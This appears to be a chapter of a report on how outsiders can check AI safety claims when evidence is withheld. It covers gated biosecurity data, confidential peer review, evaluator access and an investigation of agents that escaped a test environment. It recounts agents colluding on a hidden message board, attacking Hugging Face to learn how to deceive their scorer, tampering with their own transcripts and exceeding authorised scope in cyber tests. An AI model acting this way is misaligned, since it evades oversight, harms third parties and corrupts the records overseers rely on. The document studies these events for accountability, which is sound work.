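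Suppose two teams each run the same attack on the same version of S ten times. One team sees 3 successes and the other sees 6. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the attack really has the same success rate for both teams. Altogether there are 9 successes in 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 runs succeed. In 31,060 of them the first team has 3 successes or fewer, and in another 31,060 it has 6 or more. So

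p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, so the results do not conflict. The second team would have needed 9 successes to contradict the first by the usual standard, in which a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference.

The two results don't confirm each other either. With 95% confidence intervals, 3 successes in 10 runs fit a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 fit one from about 26% to 88%. If both teams kept running the attack and their success rates stayed at 30% and 60%, the evidence would build up as follows.

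| Runs per team | Successes | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.04 |

Planning on 30 runs each is still risky. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, random variation could easily hide the difference. Each team would need about 50 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more than 350 for the same chance of telling 30% from 40%. An evaluator with a few days of access and a cap on requests may not manage that many, particularly if each run takes an agent several hours.

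The calculation assumes that each run is independent and that both teams use the same version, settings and scoring rule. Running one case 50 times also gives no information about the other 99. If the teams find a real difference, the test doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is an update to S between the two tests, so Charnock and colleagues want developers to keep older versions available to evaluators after a new release.

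### A withheld dataset in biosecurity

One of the clearest examples of gated access comes from biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software that compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous proteins. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted shape similar, and the changed version might get past the software.

The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the work began when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop in October 2023. With his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker, he used AI to generate alternative versions of the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed the companies' screening. At the workshop, a biosecurity official at the US National Security Council advised the researchers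 not to distribute their paper.

The full study appeared in *Science* two years later. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins and found that screening tools did not detect them reliably. The team, which included people from the screening industry, then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

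The study used computers to test whether software would flag a sequence, and the researchers did not make the toxins to see whether they worked. But anyone with the sequences and code would have candidate toxins designed to look unfamiliar and the means to generate more. This is the payload problem in another field, and the patches do not entirely solve it, since a DNA company may be slow to install them or may not screen orders at all.

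The researchers therefore published the paper and placed the sensitive data and methods under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in tiers based on how dangerous it could be, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. The tiers are useful because different checks need different material. For example, someone testing whether a screening tool catches the published variants needs the sequences but not the software that designed them.

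The most visible use of the withheld data so far is by largely the same team. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues took 5,505 sequences from the original set, mostly variants that at least three of the four screening tools had caught. They cut the sequences into fragments, as a customer might do to disguise an order, and ran about 700,000 fragments through four patched tools. They also ran about 170,000 fragments from harmless proteins to measure false alarms. Two of the tools worked well without further changes. A third missed many dangerous fragments and a fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but other versions from those two tools' providers did better.

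This follow-up shows that the stored data are complete enough to support new experiments. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can check the original finding, because several of its authors work for companies that make or use the screening tools, and one works for IBBIS. The researchers again withheld their supplementary data and directed applicants to IBBIS. They don't report how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved, or how long a decision takes.

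Another group, which included scientists at NIST, tested part of the concern without using dangerous proteins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, describes making redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory and measuring whether the new versions still worked. Wittmann and colleagues say the results suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. Some of the researchers took part in both studies, so this was not a fully independent check, but another laboratory could repeat it without the toxin data.

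### A proposal for confidential peer review

IBBIS decides who may see the material from particular studies. Vishwarupe and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, want something similar to become routine at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They propose three tiers of disclosure for papers claiming that an advanced model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

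| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the organisation | Background only; it can't justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold |

Authors would list each safety claim, choose a tier and explain the choice. They would also state which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with what safeguards, and describe the remaining uncertainty. For a controlled claim, they would send the withheld material to a secure host, such as a government AI institute. The host would remove the authors' names and pass the material to a panel of five to seven people. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim.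 The other reviewers would assess the rest of the paper as usual. If the withheld material isn't hazardous, one qualified reviewer could replace the panel.

The paper illustrates this with an invented study whose authors claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The panel accepts the claim with caveats. The AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors had not allowed for this in their calculation. They also had not tested the model as an agent or checked whether it could tell it was being tested. A reader would learn all this without seeing any of the prompts.

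The panel would start in the second year as a pilot, reviewing at most five papers per conference cycle. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that five papers would take 200 to 300 hours of panel time, or 40 to 60 hours each. With five to seven members, each person would spend about 6 to 12 hours on each paper. That is enough time to read a sample of cases, inspect the scoring and question the conclusions, but hardly enough to repeat a large evaluation. The panel would mostly examine a preserved record that the public can't see, so its approval would not mean that it had reproduced the results.

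Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections:

- Some material is too dangerous to release. They reply that the controlled tier doesn't require public release, and that ethics boards already review confidential medical data in a similar way.
- Companies don't need a conference's approval to influence policy. They reply that companies still submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it credibility.
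- Stricter rules would drive companies away. They reply that a company can always make a narrower claim, and that its refusal to let even a confidential panel look is itself informative.
- Models behave differently once they are in use. They reply that authors would have to say what conditions they tested, so readers could see how far the result applies.
- A confidential panel could leak material or favour the companies. They propose fixed three-year terms, access logs and strict rules on conflicts of interest, including recusal for anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years.

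The replies about company behaviour are the least convincing. A developer that dislikes the rules can publish the same claim in its own release documents, which NeurIPS doesn't control, and many of the most important claims already appear there. The conflict-of-interest rules could also leave too few reviewers, since Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies. But the restricted tier needs neither a panel nor a secure host, so any conference or journal could decide now that evidence nobody outside the company has seen can't support a claim that a model is safe to release.

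### Security risks of outside access

Each additional person with access to withheld material could lose it, steal it or have their password stolen. With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues examined these dangers in workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They identify seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Any of these could lead to someone misusing the model to cause harm.

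The report then rates each risk as low, medium or high for different types of access. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. Sending prompts is among the least risky, although someone who sends enough of them can train a cheaper copy on the answers. Access to evaluation data and results also ranks low overall but high for accidental exposure, which is the main danger for an evaluator who holds a set of working attacks. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the report describes them as indicative.

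In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model whose weights it had not released to the public. The complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Screening applicants could not prevent copying once they had the files. Many proposals therefore keep the model on the developer's servers, sometimes inside a secure enclave (covered in the section on cryptographic and hardware proofs).

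Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions for both sides, such as accounts that expire automatically, limits on what each evaluator can reach, session logs and prompt notice of any breach. Some of these could weaken the evidence. If a developer logs everything the evaluators do, it can learn their test cases and train against them. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. If the evaluators delete their transcripts when the contract ends, nobody can re-score the results later, so the contract should provide for someone both sides trust to keep a sealed copy.

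The model under test can cause harm too. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyber tests run by two outside evaluators. UK AISI had given agents internet access to make its test more realistic, and had switched off filters that would have hidden what the model could do. It found 19 events outside the authorised scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The agents' instructions had not specified how they could use the open internet. Monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and UK AISI contained it within about an hour of detection.

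The other evaluator, the security company Irregular, had intended its test to be offline, but someone misconfigured the environment. An invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site. Irregular paused the evaluations. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data. OpenAI stressed that both tests ran with reduced safeguards, in settings that ordinary customers don't get.

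These incidents fall partly outside the RUSI framework, which mentions misbehaviour by the model but focuses on people who misuse access or make mistakes. They also complicate the case for deeper access, because a model without filters is more dangerous to test. Evaluators who want realistic conditions need stronger isolation and closer monitoring, which take time and money that small organisations may not have.

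OpenAI said it would review how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and how it sets rules for monitoring and stopping tests. Some of this is plainly necessary, but it would also give the company more influence over how outsiders test its products.

### Who gets access, and who decides

The developer of a commercial model usually decides who gets access to it. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that access varies widely between companies, some of which give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A company may refuse an applicant because of a real security concern, because it has no staff to supervise the work, or because it expects an embarrassing result, and an outsider often can't tell which. Evaluators who depend on the company for future access may also hesitate to criticise it.

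An outside committee such as the one at IBBIS removes some of the developer's control, but its members still have to judge what counts as dangerous. James Diggans, who works at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and helped write both screening studies, said in remarks published by the National Academies that the field needs "more formal norms" for making that judgment. Without them, two careful committees could reach opposite decisions about the same request.

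The access conditions also exclude people. IBBIS asks for an affiliation, which may put independent researchers at a disadvantage. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, which favours large organisations. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends stricter access for riskier tools, while balancing security against fair access. For system S, that could mean letting many researchers submit work to a server that never shows them the cases, and reserving the cases for a few people with secure facilities.

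Whoever controls the material could make access decisions easier to judge by publishing the number of applications, the number of refusals with general reasons, and the typical waiting time. They could also let refused applicants appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision. These steps would not reveal a payload, and they would let readers distinguish a finding that several unconnected teams had checked from one that outsiders could check in principle but nobody had been allowed to examine.

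## Independent evaluators: relying on the report of someone who saw the evidence

Most readers will never see the withheld material, so they depend on a report by someone who did. Suppose an outside evaluator spends a week with the laboratory's 100 attack cases and confirms that system S failed 30 of them. Readers of the report have seen neither the cases nor a repeat of the test, so they are relying on the evaluator's word. How much they should trust it depends on whether the evaluator was competent, saw enough of the evidence, was independent of the laboratory, and was free to publish.

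An evaluator's access and independence affect how much a confirmation should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader thinks the laboratory's claim is as likely to be false as true, and that the evaluator would confirm a true claim 90% of the time. If the evaluator would wrongly confirm a false claim only 10% of the time, a confirmation raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If limited access or pressure from the laboratory increases the rate of wrong confirmations to 45%, a confirmation raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45), or 67%. A report that the claim is false is more believable when it comes from an evaluator who depends on the laboratory's goodwill, because that evaluator has acted against their own interest.

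### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days later and announced this on 21 July. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI, would assess how the models had behaved. The security company CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks.

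Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the assessment with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

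The investigators' agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six of the questions closely matched a proposal that METR had published shortly before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* calls the last of these one of the proposal's central questions. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security damage, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the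 company's own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI set the dates too, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators read came from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents during a training run in May, and between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The investigators examined neither event. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

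### How much of the record the investigators saw

Outsiders who rely on a company for evidence need a way to tell whether they have all of it. The investigators couldn't tell on their first visit. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a wider selection. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. They came to about 1.2 million entries because the agents had broken large files into many small pieces. The entries made up the 70,000 messages and files once they were reassembled.

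| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the message board |

After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They asked for broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need much more time to assemble the broader data.

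On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by picking 100 messages at random and searching their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author of only three. With a sample that small, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the transcripts. After allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

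The company invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. They drew another 100 messages and this time found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. For six more, they couldn't find the action but identified the likely author. They couldn't trace the remaining message to anyone.

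This test also gives some protection against a company that withholds evidence, because a missing transcript leaves messages without an author. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages, a random sample of 100 messages would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including fewer than two without an author. But the check would probably miss the removal of a single important agent, and it can't detect the removal of a transcript together with its messages. It also provides little information about agents that communicated elsewhere. The investigators found signs of other channels but believed these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

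The extra data changed the findings and the team's confidence in them. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that before the third visit, the team knew the agents were using the language of teamwork but couldn't tell how much of it was play-acting. With nearly complete transcripts, they could follow individual projects from one agent to the next and see that the coordination was real. They also learned that a term they had taken for a phase of one of these projects was an agent's name.

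Investigators can have access to a company and still lack the evidence they need. By 6 August, the investigators had visited the company twice, interviewed its researchers and read its internal records, but they still lacked most of the transcripts related to the attack. A report that said only that outsiders had "full cooperation" would have sounded equally convincing before and after the third visit. The account of the sampling test is more useful because it helps readers judge how much the investigators could have missed. But readers have to take its numbers on trust, so they can never check this kind of testimony for themselves.

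A few facts have outside support. Hugging Face, which keeps its own records, reported that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with that date. When the victim of an attack holds separate evidence, an evaluator can compare the two accounts without publishing either.

### Altered transcripts

The investigators mostly had to work from preserved records because they couldn't query or rerun the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigation therefore depended on the records being reliable, but some of the agents had tampered with them.

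In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded command was not the one that ran, or the agent had changed the output. This count is a minimum because the automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could recognise them partly because the agents had not altered their written reasoning, so a transcript might show an agent planning to fake an entry and then celebrating when it worked.

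More skilful tampering might have left no trace. The investigators thought this unlikely, because they would have expected to also find half-successful attempts that were better than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery. That is a reasonable inference but not proof. Logs that the agents could not reach, described in the section on preserved records, would have given firmer assurance.

The transcripts also had ordinary gaps. Some stopped early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's sandbox restarted. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. The message board contents have a different weakness, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators saw failed attempts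 to delete messages but no successful ones, and they had no transcripts from those last days.

OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. Their report therefore relies partly on OpenAI's word that it gave them the originals.

### Analysis by AI

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 working years to read. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted the transcripts, looked for particular kinds of behaviour and picked out passages for the humans to read. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that they used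 about $400,000 worth.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how strictly an agent interpreted its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts had shown a clear interest in tampering with their records, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

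GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule that out and doubted they would have noticed. Cotra said on the podcast that if the model had tried to hide the worst material, "our methodology was completely not robust to that".

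These problems affect some conclusions more than others. When an analysis agent surfaced a passage in which an agent discussed attacking Hugging Face, a human could read it, but no human could read everything the searches had passed over. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is therefore one of the weaker results in the report, though also one of the more reassuring. It depends on a search that found almost nothing, run by a model with a known tendency to be charitable, and the investigators acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

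In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) treated the episode as a real-world test of whether people can counter rogue AI with their own AI, and judged that the idea "came up short". The investigators are more favourable. They are less sure of their understanding than they would be for a simpler incident, but say they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time without AI. A second model from another developer would have helped, since it would have been less likely to share the first model's blind spots. Readers asked whether OpenAI had allowed this. Running an open model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

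### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators agreed with OpenAI at the start that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. OpenAI reviewed several drafts between 1 and 24 August and also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators made corrections and edits in response.

The published report opens with a statement that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers of a heavily edited document can't otherwise tell whether the missing parts would have changed its meaning, and here someone who had read both versions tells them that they would not. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe, the investigators could have changed the statement to say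 so, which gave the company a reason to compromise.

The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the draft, not what the investigators never saw. The investigators decided for themselves what was "important to our conclusions", and a reader with a different question might have cared about something they considered minor. The statement also doesn't cover changes of tone, and a report can keep every fact and still become gentler after several rounds of comments from the company it describes.

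OpenAI also limited how much raw evidence the public version of the report could include. The private version contained over 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell an agent's words from an investigator's interpretation. They used a second kind of bracket wherever they weren't sure what the agent had meant, and in one case they were too unsure to offer a paraphrase.

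Thirty excerpts from about 1,300 transcripts can show that a kind of reasoning occurred, but not how common it was. OpenAI's own technical report offered even less. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, although OpenAI's accompanying blog post includes a number of short excerpts. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

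Some of the marked redactions prevent readers from checking individual figures. The investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity was lost from the transcripts when sandboxes restarted. They calculated 7.5% but concluded that the true figure was 3–4%. OpenAI redacted part of the method and the reasons for the lower figure. The missing explanation matters little here because tracing messages to their authors gave a consistent result, but in another report a similar redaction could hide the weakest step in an argument.

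METR also disclosed in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that a harsh report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in next time. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few evaluators are so open about this kind of pressure. METR doesn't specify which judgement calls were affected, so readers can't tell where the wording may have been softened.

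### The critics and the reply

The report drew strong criticism in the comments on its LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One commenter thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow, given that agents had also taken control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that a company has broad editorial control over a report if it can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense," the commenter wrote, adding that OpenAI got the publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

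A third critic objected that the agents' habit of working together began before the period the investigators examined. The critic argued that the investigators should have asked for the earlier records and, if OpenAI refused, withdrawn or at least called the gap serious.

One commenter pointed out that root causes were outside the agreed scope, as the report says. Another noted that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate. The investigators answer more fully in the report, arguing that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, even while the company is still working out what happened. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, say the broader data greatly strengthened the report, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

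The criticism of the scope is the stronger of the two. Readers most want to know why the models behaved as they did and whether it could happen again, and they have to rely mainly on OpenAI for both answers. The company says, for instance, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also says that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses. Both claims are reassuring and serve the company's interests, but the METR and Redwood investigation didn't test either of them.

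The report was independent in some respects. The investigators told OpenAI that its first selection of data was inadequate, showed that the second covered a minority of the relevant activity, and published both facts. Their account of the motive also differs from the company's. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it too says that the agents were trying to satisfy the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already believed their tasks were impossible and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to deceive the scorer. Deceiving the scorer is arguably worse than looking up solutions, so a report written for public relations would be unlikely to include that finding.

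Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it seems, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work for its own report, and the investigators relied on data that OpenAI had collected.

### Two lighter forms of review

Few findings justify six days on site and $400,000 of computing. An evaluator can also review a company's method, or compare the company's full risk report with the published version.

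| Form | What the evaluator examines | What readers learn | What may remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site investigation | Records of what the system did, and interviews with staff | An outsider's account of events | Anything outside the agreed scope or missing from the records |
| Methodology review | The test plan, sample data and early results | Whether the method was sound and which advice the company took | The final results |
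| Review of an unredacted risk report | The company's full argument | Whether the published version misleads | The evidence behind the argument |

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) is an example of the second form. OpenAI was about to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone train the model further. To see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, the company trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. The reviewers received a draft paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini, and then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

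OpenAI wanted only recommendations that improved the tests or added new ones, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and rated six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR counted eight as implemented and one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. METR's request for further checks on a biology test called ProtocolQA led to a correction. The test mattered because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the expert baseline. The version in use turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

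The main advantage of a methodology review is that it takes place while the company can still change the test, so the reviewer can improve the evidence as well as judge it, unlike an investigator who arrives after an incident. But METR ran no tests of its own, and a sound plan doesn't guarantee that the company carried it out properly.

The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was about the criteria for deciding that a model has reached a dangerous level. OpenAI at first described a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had fixed before seeing the results. It didn't say what the limits were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. A reviewer could easily verify the claim in confidence by seeing the thresholds before the test and confirming afterwards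 that they hadn't changed. A hash commitment could serve the same purpose.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. When discussing how OpenAI responded to the recommendation on thresholds, METR had originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. Because METR disclosed the edit, readers know that a relevant comparison exists, but not what it showed.

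In the third form, the company writes a report about its own risks, publishes a redacted version, and gives the full text to an outside reviewer, who says publicly whether the redactions mislead. Suppose the laboratory's public report on system S says that its safeguards stopped nearly all attacks, and the next paragraph is blacked out. The public version is fair if that paragraph describes how one filter works, but if it says that the laboratory left out the most successful type of attack, the public version is misleading even though every visible sentence is true. The reviewer can tell readers whether the public version is fair or misleading without disclosing the paragraph.

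Such a review is quick, and the company has little reason to refuse it on security grounds, since the reviewer doesn't need the payload or the model. But the reviewer is only comparing two documents, so if the laboratory miscounted its failures, both will contain the same wrong number. To check the number, the reviewer would also need the preserved record of the tests, and a careful review should state whether they had it.

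### Conditions for embedded evaluators

In all these arrangements, the company decides when to call in outsiders and what to ask them. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to its staff's, could notice problems without waiting for an invitation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

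Such a pledge leaves the terms open. Six days after Amodei's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions that its signatories considered the least companies should accept. The more than 100 signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a member of METR's policy staff, all of whom signed as individuals. The August investigation, which preceded the letter, met some of the conditions better than others.

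| Condition in the letter | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings | No fee, but free computing; OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, which can report their disagreements | Three people from two organisations wrote a single report |
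| Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit and protects only listed interests, such as intellectual property, security and privacy | Detailed account of methods, access and terms; OpenAI made redactions to protect intellectual property |
| Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues even if the findings are unwelcome | METR acknowledged its reliance on good relationships with companies |
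| Evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work | Datasets on request, interviews with staff, no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

The condition on access would have made the most practical difference in August. Investigators with the same access as OpenAI's own could have run the search for transcripts on the first day, instead of discovering on the second visit that they had less than a third of the relevant activity. The same access would not have let them test the research model if OpenAI had also withdrawn it from its own researchers.

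Intellectual property could be a large loophole, because a company could describe almost any detail of its models that way. The letter accepts it as a reason for redaction, and OpenAI cited it as a reason for limiting the excerpts of reasoning and removing parts of the calculation on missing activity. The letter allows redactions only for critical interests and calls for a time limit on redaction, which would keep a company from delaying a report indefinitely. But it doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical.

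Funding is just as hard to settle. METR's policy is to take no payment from companies for such assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts free computing, and the August investigation would have been very expensive without it. An evaluator that needs $400,000 worth of a company's product for six days of work depends on that company even if the company pays it nothing. The letter calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report, without specifying who should provide it. A fund that many companies paid into but didn't control would weaken the link between any one company's money and the verdict on it, though evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.

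Embedding evaluators in a company carries a risk that the letter doesn't discuss. People who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and understanding the company's reasons better makes those reasons easier to accept. Rotating evaluators would help, as would having a second, outside organisation read the same evidence. The signatories say that embedded evaluation should add to wider outside access, not replace it.

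They also want conditions like theirs standardised, codified and enforced. The forum already has its own standard, AEF-1, which a few evaluators have begun to use, but companies can decline such terms. One of the critics on LessWrong wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an accident. The commenter suggested that if companies wouldn't do this voluntarily, the law should require it for incidents above a set level of severity.

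The July incident offers some support for compulsory investigation. OpenAI says that, as early as late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn the significance of this. Outsiders learned of the problem after the agents attacked another company, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own models. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked whether anyone would have known if the agents had never broken into an outside service. Cotra replied that no industry-wide or mandatory process exists for tracking and reporting such incidents.

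## Delayed publication: releasing details after the flaw is repaired

Coordinated disclosure keeps evidence private only for a limited time, whereas an investigation like the one at OpenAI keeps most of it private permanently. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can repair it, gives them an agreed time to fix it, and then publishes. Until then, readers have only the word of the finder and perhaps of the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product). Afterwards, anyone can examine the operational details, including people whom no developer or committee would have approved.

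Security researchers developed delayed publication for ordinary software. One of the best-documented versions comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, including other companies'.

### The calendar of a disclosure

From 2021 until November 2026, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a repair. If a vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the repair before publishing the details, so that users could install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a vendor that releases its repair on day 47, which puts publication on day 77.

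| Day | Step | What it adds to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed private report | Two parties now know exactly what the claim is |
| 0–47 | The vendor examines the report and confirms the flaw | Someone with a reason to deny the flaw agrees that it exists |
| 47 | The vendor releases a repair | Both sides can test whether the attack still works |
| 47–77 | Users install the repair | Nothing about the finding, but publication becomes less dangerous |
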